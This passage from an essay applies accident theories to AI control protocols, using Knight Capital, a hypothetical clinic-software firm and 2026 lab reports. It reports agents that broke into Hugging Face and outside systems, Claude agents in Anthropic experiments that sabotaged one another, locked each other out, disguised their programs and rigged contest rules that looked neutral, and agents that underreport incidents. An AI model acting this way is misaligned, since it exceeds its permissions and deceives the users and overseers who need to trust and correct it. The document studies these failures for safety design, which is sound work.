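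Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 refineries and found a statistically significant link between their resources and how often they accidentally released hazardous substances. He suggested that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as from the process itself. This fits Leveson's objection that people choose how tightly to couple a system. It also fits Hopkins's view, since a refinery short of money may simply be badly maintained.

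Sammarco instead had 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. They found the complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. That supports Perrow's premise that complexity confuses operators, but the experiment couldn't show whether it also causes serious accidents. Overall, the statistics give the theory some support, but they are too weak for a firm to estimate how much safer it would become by simplifying its systems.

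### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The American broker Knight Capital illustrates the dangers of speed. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market, according to the US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013).

Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones, still contained code that the company had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signaled to this code when an order was complete, but did not retest the code. In 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the old code's activation switch and was supposed to replace that code on all eight servers.

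| Time | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | A technician left the new software off one server | A second person to check the installation |
| 1 August, 8:01 | Knight's system began emailing staff about an error that named the old code, and sent 97 such emails before trading opened | Anyone whose job was to read them |
| 9:30 | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping | An automatic limit on orders |
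| Next 45 minutes | Staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading | A procedure for deciding when to disconnect it |

The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no alarms, couldn't block orders, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but no software enforced it. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in under a second:

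6,650,000,000 ÷ (45 × 60) ≈ 2,500,000 dollars a second

An automatic limit might therefore have prevented nearly all of the loss, while even a very alert employee would have been far too late. A federal rule had required brokers to have such limits since 2011. Knight's staff had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm complied. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, which is the kind of question Leveson's method starts with.

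Several small faults combined unexpectedly at Knight Capital, much as Perrow describes. But the SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure, so the case is better evidence that tight coupling is dangerous than that some accidents are unavoidable.

### How much time is enough?

An institution is loosely coupled enough to correct a particular fault if

time from first sign to harm > time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

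Extra time to correct a problem helps only if someone notices the problem and acts on it. Knight had 89 minutes to act on the first email before the market opened, but nobody detected the problem. OpenAI detected its agents' activity two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but its responders decided not to stop the test.

The condition can hold for one danger and fail for another in the same firm. Suppose that at the clinic-software firm a patient takes a wrong dose no sooner than two hours after it first appears on a screen. An employee needs 30 minutes to decide what to do and 10 minutes to withdraw a release:

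| Situation | First sign to harm | Detect | Decide | Stop | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, reported by a clinic | 2 hours | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
| Wrong dose, found by a program that compares screens with the database | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | Yes |
| The same, with nobody on duty until morning | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 10 minutes | No |
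| An agent sends patient records to an outside address | 5 seconds | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | No |

The firm can solve the third problem by not releasing changes in the evening, or by letting the comparison program withdraw a release without waiting for a person. People could not realistically react fast enough to solve the fourth, so the firm has to prevent it by giving agents no way to send records outside the firm.

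Large numbers of agents can also use up the time available for correction, even if each agent is slow. An employee who needs 30 minutes for each alert can handle 16 in an eight-hour day. If the agents generate 20 a day, the backlog grows by four every day, and after a five-day week a new alert waits more than a full working day. A firm that met the condition at the start of the week would no longer meet it by the end, even though its software had not changed.

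OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets targets for two parts of the response time. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the alert is severe and staff can't clear it within another 30 minutes, the rule is to pause, so a long argument can't use up the time that remains.

The total is about an hour, plus the time it takes to carry out the pause. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed nearly 13 hours to spread through its systems, so an hour would have been quick enough. It would have been too slow at Knight, where everything was over in 45 minutes. It may become too slow for AI agents as well. If they halved the time they needed every year, 13 hours would fall below one hour in four years:

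13 ÷ 2⁴ ≈ 0.8

The rule also sets no limit on how long a problem can go unnoticed, because the first 30 minutes begin only when the monitoring detects something. OpenAI is trying to catch problems sooner with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. At higher speeds, software would probably have to do the pausing too, and people would decide only whether to lift the pause.

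### Where groups of agents lie

The clinic-software firm is fairly complex by Perrow's signs. Its agents share a model, its pages share code, and its staff judge most changes from indirect evidence such as test results. Its coupling is fairly loose, since most changes can wait until the next day, so it is closer to a university than to a nuclear plant on Perrow's chart. But interactions between agents may make an institution more complex and more tightly coupled than its designers intended, and Anthropic has looked for such effects.

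In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a shared server. They told each copy to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model they tested.

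Every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down one another's work, locked one another out of the server and disguised their own programs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved when time ran out. Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace, so the more capable agents used force sooner as well as reaching better settlements.

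Agents can also reach a truce without correction by people. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to step in, as good employees would. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents ended the conflict without a person choosing the outcome. They held a performance contest between the three versions, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. The agent that favoured the Rust language had looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but help it win.

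Anthropic designed the experiment to produce a conflict, but says it was inspired by something the company had seen in actual use. A sensible firm would tell its agents about one another, but contradictory instructions are common in real offices. The clinic-software firm could avoid most of the danger by letting only one agent at a time change a given part of the product. Some agents would have to wait, but a person would have time to notice that two tickets contradict each other.

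In other experiments, very similar agents tended to act the same way. In one, 30 copies of an agent worked on a game, and 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents had to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all tried to get ahead by repeating their requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

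People competing for the same resource would probably have tried a wider variety of approaches, and some would have given up or come back later. These differences reduce and spread out the load without anyone having to plan it. Identical agents lack them, so a shared system can go from normal to overloaded almost at once. Each agent's request might have been harmless by itself, which makes this harm different from reviewers missing the same defect. A program that limited every agent to one request every ten seconds would cut the peak rate 300-fold, whether or not the agents cooperated.

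Anthropic also tested whether a group can correct itself when its members already have the necessary information between them. Four agents discussed a decision between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favored the right one. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

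This mistake, which groups of people also make, weakens the hope that one well-informed agent will be enough to stop a bad release. If only one reviewing agent has read a pharmacist's note, the note might never influence the decision. The firm would do better to put such notes where every reviewer sees them, or to give one agent all the evidence. The newest model scored much better, which suggests that upgrades will help. However, all of these experiments used Claude models, and Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds and from different developers to behave less uniformly.

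### What slack costs

Loosening a system usually makes it less efficient. *Accidents, Normal* cites Canadian reactors, which are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. Companies use AI agents largely for their speed, so they may be reluctant to slow them down.

Some kinds of slack are less of a burden than they look. If the clinic-software firm holds every release for a day, it still ships 200 changes a day, each a day later. By contrast, having people read all 200 changes, at ten minutes each, would take about 33 hours a day, or the full-time work of more than four of the firm's twelve employees. But a hold helps only if someone or something examines the changes during it, which did not happen in the weeks that Google's program waited without notifying anyone. The firm would also need to exempt withdrawals from the hold, or a known wrong dose would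 stay on the screen for another day.

Keeping agents separate can also require little extra computing, if the work divides neatly. Anthropic compared two ways of searching open-source software for security weaknesses. Agents working alone on assigned sections found 21. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266, but it used about four times as much computing and could search anywhere. In the sections assigned to the separate agents, the two methods used about the same amount of computing per weakness found. They found mostly different weaknesses, with only 12 in common, so a company that used only one method would miss some.

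Separation is harder when the parts of a project depend on one another. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game in 12 hours. Agents running on the older models produced hundreds of conflicting changes, then abandoned many of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided this by rarely touching one another's files, which made their work less interdependent, though they had no instructions to do so. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and combined most of their work. All the games were bad, so the experiment shows little about how much the separation reduced quality.

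OpenAI's experience gives a better idea of what such precautions require of a large company. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced the standing permissions in its research systems and isolated risky work from the internet. In August a significant number of its projects were still waiting to move to the more secure systems. OpenAI describes the cost and delay to its research as great.

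A company that has just had a serious incident will accept such delays more readily than one that hasn't. After a few quiet years, the same pause looks like waste, and a competitor without it can release sooner. If budgets produce tight coupling, as Wolf suggests, a firm could lose its slack through a series of reasonable savings. Cutting the pause from a day to an hour would save time every day, and the firm might not notice the problem until a fault took two hours to appear.

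### Is software easier to stop than a reactor?

There is a good argument that AI institutions can escape Perrow's dangerous cell more easily than nuclear plants can. A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, whereas a paused program does nothing. A software firm can test a change on a copy of its system with invented patients, keep yesterday's version, and restore it if the new one fails. OpenAI stopped two weeks of training and could then resume it.

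Perrow himself found some reassurance in how the year 2000 computer problem turned out. Many people had feared that computers unable to handle the date would set off a chain of failures around the world. Perrow wrote that there were many failures but they stayed isolated, and that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He gave some of the credit to extensive repairs beforehand and to people watching closely for trouble.

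Going back to an earlier version can also make things worse, as it did at Knight. While the faulty orders were going out, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained the old code, and incoming orders still carried the switch that activated it, so the seven servers began to fail in the same way as the eighth. Disconnecting the router from the market would have been much safer than trying to repair it while it traded.

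A firm also cannot roll back what its software has already done to other people. Knight could not undo its trades by deleting the code. OpenAI could stop its agents, but they had already reached systems outside its control, including those of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, according to Axios. A clinic cannot take back a dose a patient has swallowed. The advantage of software is therefore greatest before its effects leave the institution, and the firm should put its longest delays and tightest permissions at that point.

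The firm also needs to know that it can withdraw a release quickly enough. It could run a drill every month by withdrawing a release from a test clinic, without warning the employee on duty, and timing each step from the first alert to the restored screen. If the slowest drill takes longer than the two hours before a patient could take a wrong dose, the firm has to slow its releases or automate the withdrawal.

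## What each view implies for AI control protocols

The designers of an AI control protocol must decide in advance how much monitoring, restriction and review to use, and what happens when a model misbehaves. The table shows what each view would recommend for the clinic-software firm's five decisions.

| Decision | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory | Systems safety | Sceptics about groups of aligned models | Where they agree |
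|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many checks, and of what kind | Varied reviewers who see different evidence | Fewer connections between parts before more checks | A check for each constraint, with a named controller | A better model first, then tests of the whole team | Another copy of the same reviewer adds little |
| Who may stop the work | Whoever sees the danger, with no penalty for a false alarm | Anyone, if stopping is always safe | The controller responsible for the constraint | Any objector, with power over the whole group | Any reviewer may hold an unreleased change |
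| How much delay to accept | Time for drills and for examining alarms | As much as the work can bear | As long as the feedback takes to arrive | Time to retest after every change of model | Nothing should ship faster than people can correct it |
| How to treat near misses | Reward the reports | Look for hidden connections and remove them | Find the constraint that nobody enforced | Turn each one into a test for the team | Record them all, and correct more than the agent |
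| When not to deploy | When staff can't keep up the necessary habits | When a failure could be catastrophic and nobody can simplify or slow the system | When no controller has the authority and information | When the team behaves worse than the arrangement it would replace | Some uses should wait |

Most of these recommendations are inferences, because the older theories predate AI agents. Optimists about AI institutions could accept nearly all of them and would add software limits on what each agent can see.

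### Better checks or fewer connections

A high-reliability theorist would keep the firm's three reviewers but make them less alike. One might read the ticket, another compare only the screens before and after the change, and the third run on a model from another developer. A follower of Perrow would first ask why a change to the appointments page can alter a dose.

The firm can roughly estimate the effect of both proposals. With its present checks, which share 30% of their misses, a dangerous defect reaches the clinics every 16 or 17 days. Suppose half of these defects arise because the prescriptions page shares code with other pages. Separating the code would double the interval to about 33 days, without stopping any sound work. Halving the shared fraction of misses would lengthen it nearly as much. If the firm did both, a dangerous defect would get through about every 64 days.

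Separation makes more work for programmers, who have to fix the same bug twice when two pages have their own code. Dulac and colleagues argue that designers usually connect parts to gain functions or efficiency, and that simpler, less connected designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. That seems right for a page that displays numbers, but less obviously so for a patient's record, which is useful largely because many parts of the software can read it.

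Sceptics would upgrade the model before redesigning anything, because a newer model nearly closed the gap between groups and single agents in two of the three settings that Shen and colleagues tested. This is sensible when a better model is available, but the firm doesn't control when that will be, and it can separate the code this month.

### Stopping and waiting

All four views would let any reviewer hold a change that has not yet shipped. If each of the three reviewers wrongly objects to 2% of sound changes, the firm will hold about 12 sound changes a day. One employee, spending ten minutes on each, can examine them in about two hours, which is manageable for a firm of twelve people.

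High-reliability theorists and systems engineers disagree more about withdrawing a release that clinics are already using. High-reliability theorists would let the person who sees the danger act at once. Systems engineers would worry that this person might bring back an older fault, so they would give the decision to one named employee on each shift who knows what the previous version did. The firm could combine the two approaches by letting anyone, including an agent, switch on a warning that tells doctors to check each dose against the original entry. A false warning would be a nuisance, but it couldn't put a wrong dose on the screen. The named employee would then decide whether to withdraw the release.

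Sceptics would add that an objection has to bind the whole group, so that a manager agent can't give the ticket to a more willing coder. The firm should attach every objection to the ticket, where it stays until a person clears it.

Perrow's followers would add delay almost everywhere, while systems engineers would match the delay to how long feedback takes. A staged release suits both views. If the firm has 200 clinics and ships each change to four of them a day before the rest, a fault that shows up within a day reaches only 2% of the clinics. The patients at those four clinics bear more of the risk, so the firm should ask the clinics first and watch them more closely.

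### Learning from near misses

High-reliability theory supports rewarding reports, but the hospital studies showed that the number of reports is hard to interpret. The firm can avoid this problem by comparing the reports with its software's records, which capture many of the incidents in which an agent exceeds its limits, whether or not the agent reports them. Suppose the software records 40 incidents in one month and the agents report 30 of them. The next month it records 20 and the agents report five. The firm should be more worried than before, even though recorded incidents have halved, because the share that the agents reported has fallen from 75% to 25%.

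Systems engineers would ask what allowed the agent to overstep. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, which discusses the OpenAI break-in, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may end up supplying the company's defence. They want investigators to examine the environment's design and managers' decisions. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) likewise objects that describing agents as "going rogue" presents their autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions in which they acted.

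They are right that managers chose those conditions. But a full explanation must also include the model, since another model might have stopped when it met an impossible task. The firm needs to know both why the agent overstepped and why nothing prevented it. The sceptics keep each near miss as a test for the next model, which helps the firm understand why the agent overstepped.

The firm can't rely on the law to ensure that incidents are reported, investigated independently and used to improve safety. The research organisation GovAI, in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, finds that current rules do not reliably ensure any of this. California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

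### A use the firm might refuse

Suppose that clinics ask for an agent that renews repeat prescriptions without a doctor. All four views would probably refuse at first, for different reasons:

- A high-reliability theorist would want months of practice in which a doctor approves every renewal and staff study the mistakes.
- Perrow's followers would point out that one fault could affect every clinic before anyone noticed. They might accept an agent that can only repeat an existing dose, with a day's wait before each renewal takes effect.
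- A systems engineer would ask who would notice that a patient's kidneys had got worse since the last prescription. If the blood test doesn't reach someone who can stop the renewal, the design is unsafe.
- Sceptics would run the complete team on old records and compare its decisions with those of the present arrangement.

An agent that satisfied all of them would repeat existing doses, wait a day, send any patient with new test results to a doctor, and perform at least as well as the clinics do now. It would do much less than the clinics asked for, but it might still save doctors a lot of time.

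None of the theories can determine how much risk is acceptable. Dulac and colleagues call this question "trans-scientific", Alvin Weinberg's term for questions that involve moral and political judgements as well as technical ones. The clinics and their patients should therefore have a say in deciding how much risk to accept.

### What a written safety argument can claim

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The firm might argue that its agents rarely write dangerous defects, that three reviewers catch nearly all of them, and that staff can withdraw whatever gets through.

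The claim about the reviewers depends heavily on their being independent of one another. If the firm can't show any independence, it can count only one of the three reviewers, and it has to expect a dangerous defect to reach the clinics every five days instead of every 500 days.

Testing that assumption directly would take months. To be 95% confident that all three reviewers together miss no more than one defect in 1,000, the firm would have to plant about 3,000 defects without a single joint miss. At 20 planted defects a day, this would take 150 days. If the firm changed its model during that time, it would have to start again. Many safety arguments will therefore rely on more independence than anyone has measured, and the four views imply different ways to deal with this.

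A high-reliability theorist would want evidence from ordinary working days, such as the results of unannounced drills, and a list of the warnings that would make the firm withdraw the argument. A year without incidents would be weak evidence, because it can make staff careless.

A follower of Perrow would stop multiplying the safeguards' miss rates together. They would list everything the safeguards share, such as the model, the manager agent's instructions and the ticket, and then describe the harm if all the safeguards failed in the same hour. They would rely instead on limits, such as releasing a new version to only four clinics on the first day and making it impossible for any agent to send records outside the firm.

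A systems engineer would make the safety argument one constraint at a time, naming the controller, the feedback and the assumptions that must stay true for each. Two reviewers built on different models would not count as independent if both relied on the same mistaken ticket. The argument would no longer hold once a product change broke one of its assumptions.

Sceptics would accept only tests of the team as it will actually run, and would reject even good evidence about a single model. They would want new tests whenever the firm changed the model or the agents' roles.

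The firm can use all four, but Perrow's version is probably the best place for a small company to start. Checking which clinics receive a release or which tools an agent has is much easier than measuring a joint miss rate of one in 1,000. The limits need testing too, since OpenAI wrongly believed that its agents could not reach the internet.

Under one popular proposal, a developer would have to halt if outside auditors found its safety argument unconvincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling argument that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects that, under heavy pressure to continue, weak arguments would pass and companies would carry on with the auditors' approval. Westover also thinks that a company that waits until its argument fails may stop too late, and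 that thieves could steal its methods before it deploys anything.

These objections are strong for a company building frontier models, because it can't list everything its model might do. They matter less to the clinic-software firm, which can count wrong doses and restrict what its agents can access.

### Frameworks and audits

So far, laws have focused on written promises. California and New York require large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law firm Akerman notes that neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow them. Illinois has tried to address this problem with SB 315, signed in July 2026.

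From January 2028, the Illinois law requires every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor each year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must report on the developer's internal controls and any material departures from the rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise.

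Systems engineers should find the most to like in this law, because an audit gives the state and the public feedback about whether controls work as described. In line with high-reliability theory, the law also requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously, give those employees monthly updates, and inform directors every quarter. Perrow would want developers to make their systems simpler or slower, but the law doesn't require this. It also doesn't specifically require audits to test agents working as a group.

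One weakness of the law is that developers write the frameworks they have to follow. It lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets developers define their own risk thresholds, so a company can make violations less likely by committing to less. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley expects audits to examine whether safeguards are effective as well as whether they exist. Such audits would reduce the problem, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year.

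### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and that Amodei said it could last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

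High-reliability theorists would approve of a company that stops before anything has gone wrong. The forecasting group AI Futures Project has estimated how much time the delay and some stronger measures would gain. The first three rows of the table are from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the last is from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

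| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait of the same kind | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on computing for research into new capabilities | A rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI | About a year |

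The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic can continue its other research and keep improving its methods while the large run waits. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, but the estimate assumes that it would keep the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The figures all come from one group, are very uncertain and refer to different milestones. Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days.

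The estimate of two or three days also leaves out most of what Anthropic says the delay is for. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes safety progress (learning to develop new capabilities safely) from capability restraint (holding development back when safety requires it). The estimate measures only restraint. The delay could be worth far more than three days if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, but it will have been mostly symbolic if that work achieves little.

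Outsiders can't yet tell which. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham. A better check is partly in place, because Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could report what standard the company set for January and whether the company met it.

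### Commercial pressure

Anthropic's shares began trading eleven days before it announced the delay, after a record $81 billion offering (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Almost every recommendation in the first table requires time or money, and a competitor can gain by not following it.

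Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each company gains 1 more by racing, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. A penalty for racing would change their choice only if it were greater than 1.

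Present penalties look too small to do that. A first violation of the Illinois law costs at most $1 million, and a company with revenue of $500 million takes in more than that every day:

500 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.37 million dollars

Bad publicity after an audit may worry companies more than the fine. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of separate decisions by each company. This follows from the game, because a company loses much less by slowing down when it can see its rivals slowing down too.

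Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks a leading company can also start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies often take an interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's race to stay ahead also makes others race, and that its best practices are still inadequate. Mowshowitz describes Amodei's position as a belief that "operational excellence" and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

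This disagreement is close to the old one between the Berkeley group and Perrow. In the hospital studies, hospitals that adopted high-reliability programmes got more reports but no clear fall in deaths, which is a reason to side partly with Mowshowitz. Competitors may likewise copy Anthropic's visible practices without becoming much safer.

Organizations without a profit motive can face this kind of pressure too. NASA had to keep justifying the cost of the space shuttle, and flying more often made it easier to get money. Dulac and colleagues describe how the faster schedule left less time for maintenance and testing. The shuttle had a little over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and at any given time over 3,000 of them had waivers that allowed it to fly with problems nobody had fully resolved.

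At the clinic-software firm, pressure would probably weaken some safeguards faster than others. Drills, weekly readings of the log and one-day holds take staff time or slow the product every week, so managers have a regular reason to cut them. Separate code for the prescriptions page needs maintenance, but it keeps working even when nobody is thinking about safety. A firm that expects such pressure should build as much of its protection as it can into the product.

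The firm could protect the one-day hold by writing it into its contracts with the clinics, so that it couldn't shorten the hold without their consent. A rival could still offer same-day updates, and some clinics would switch.
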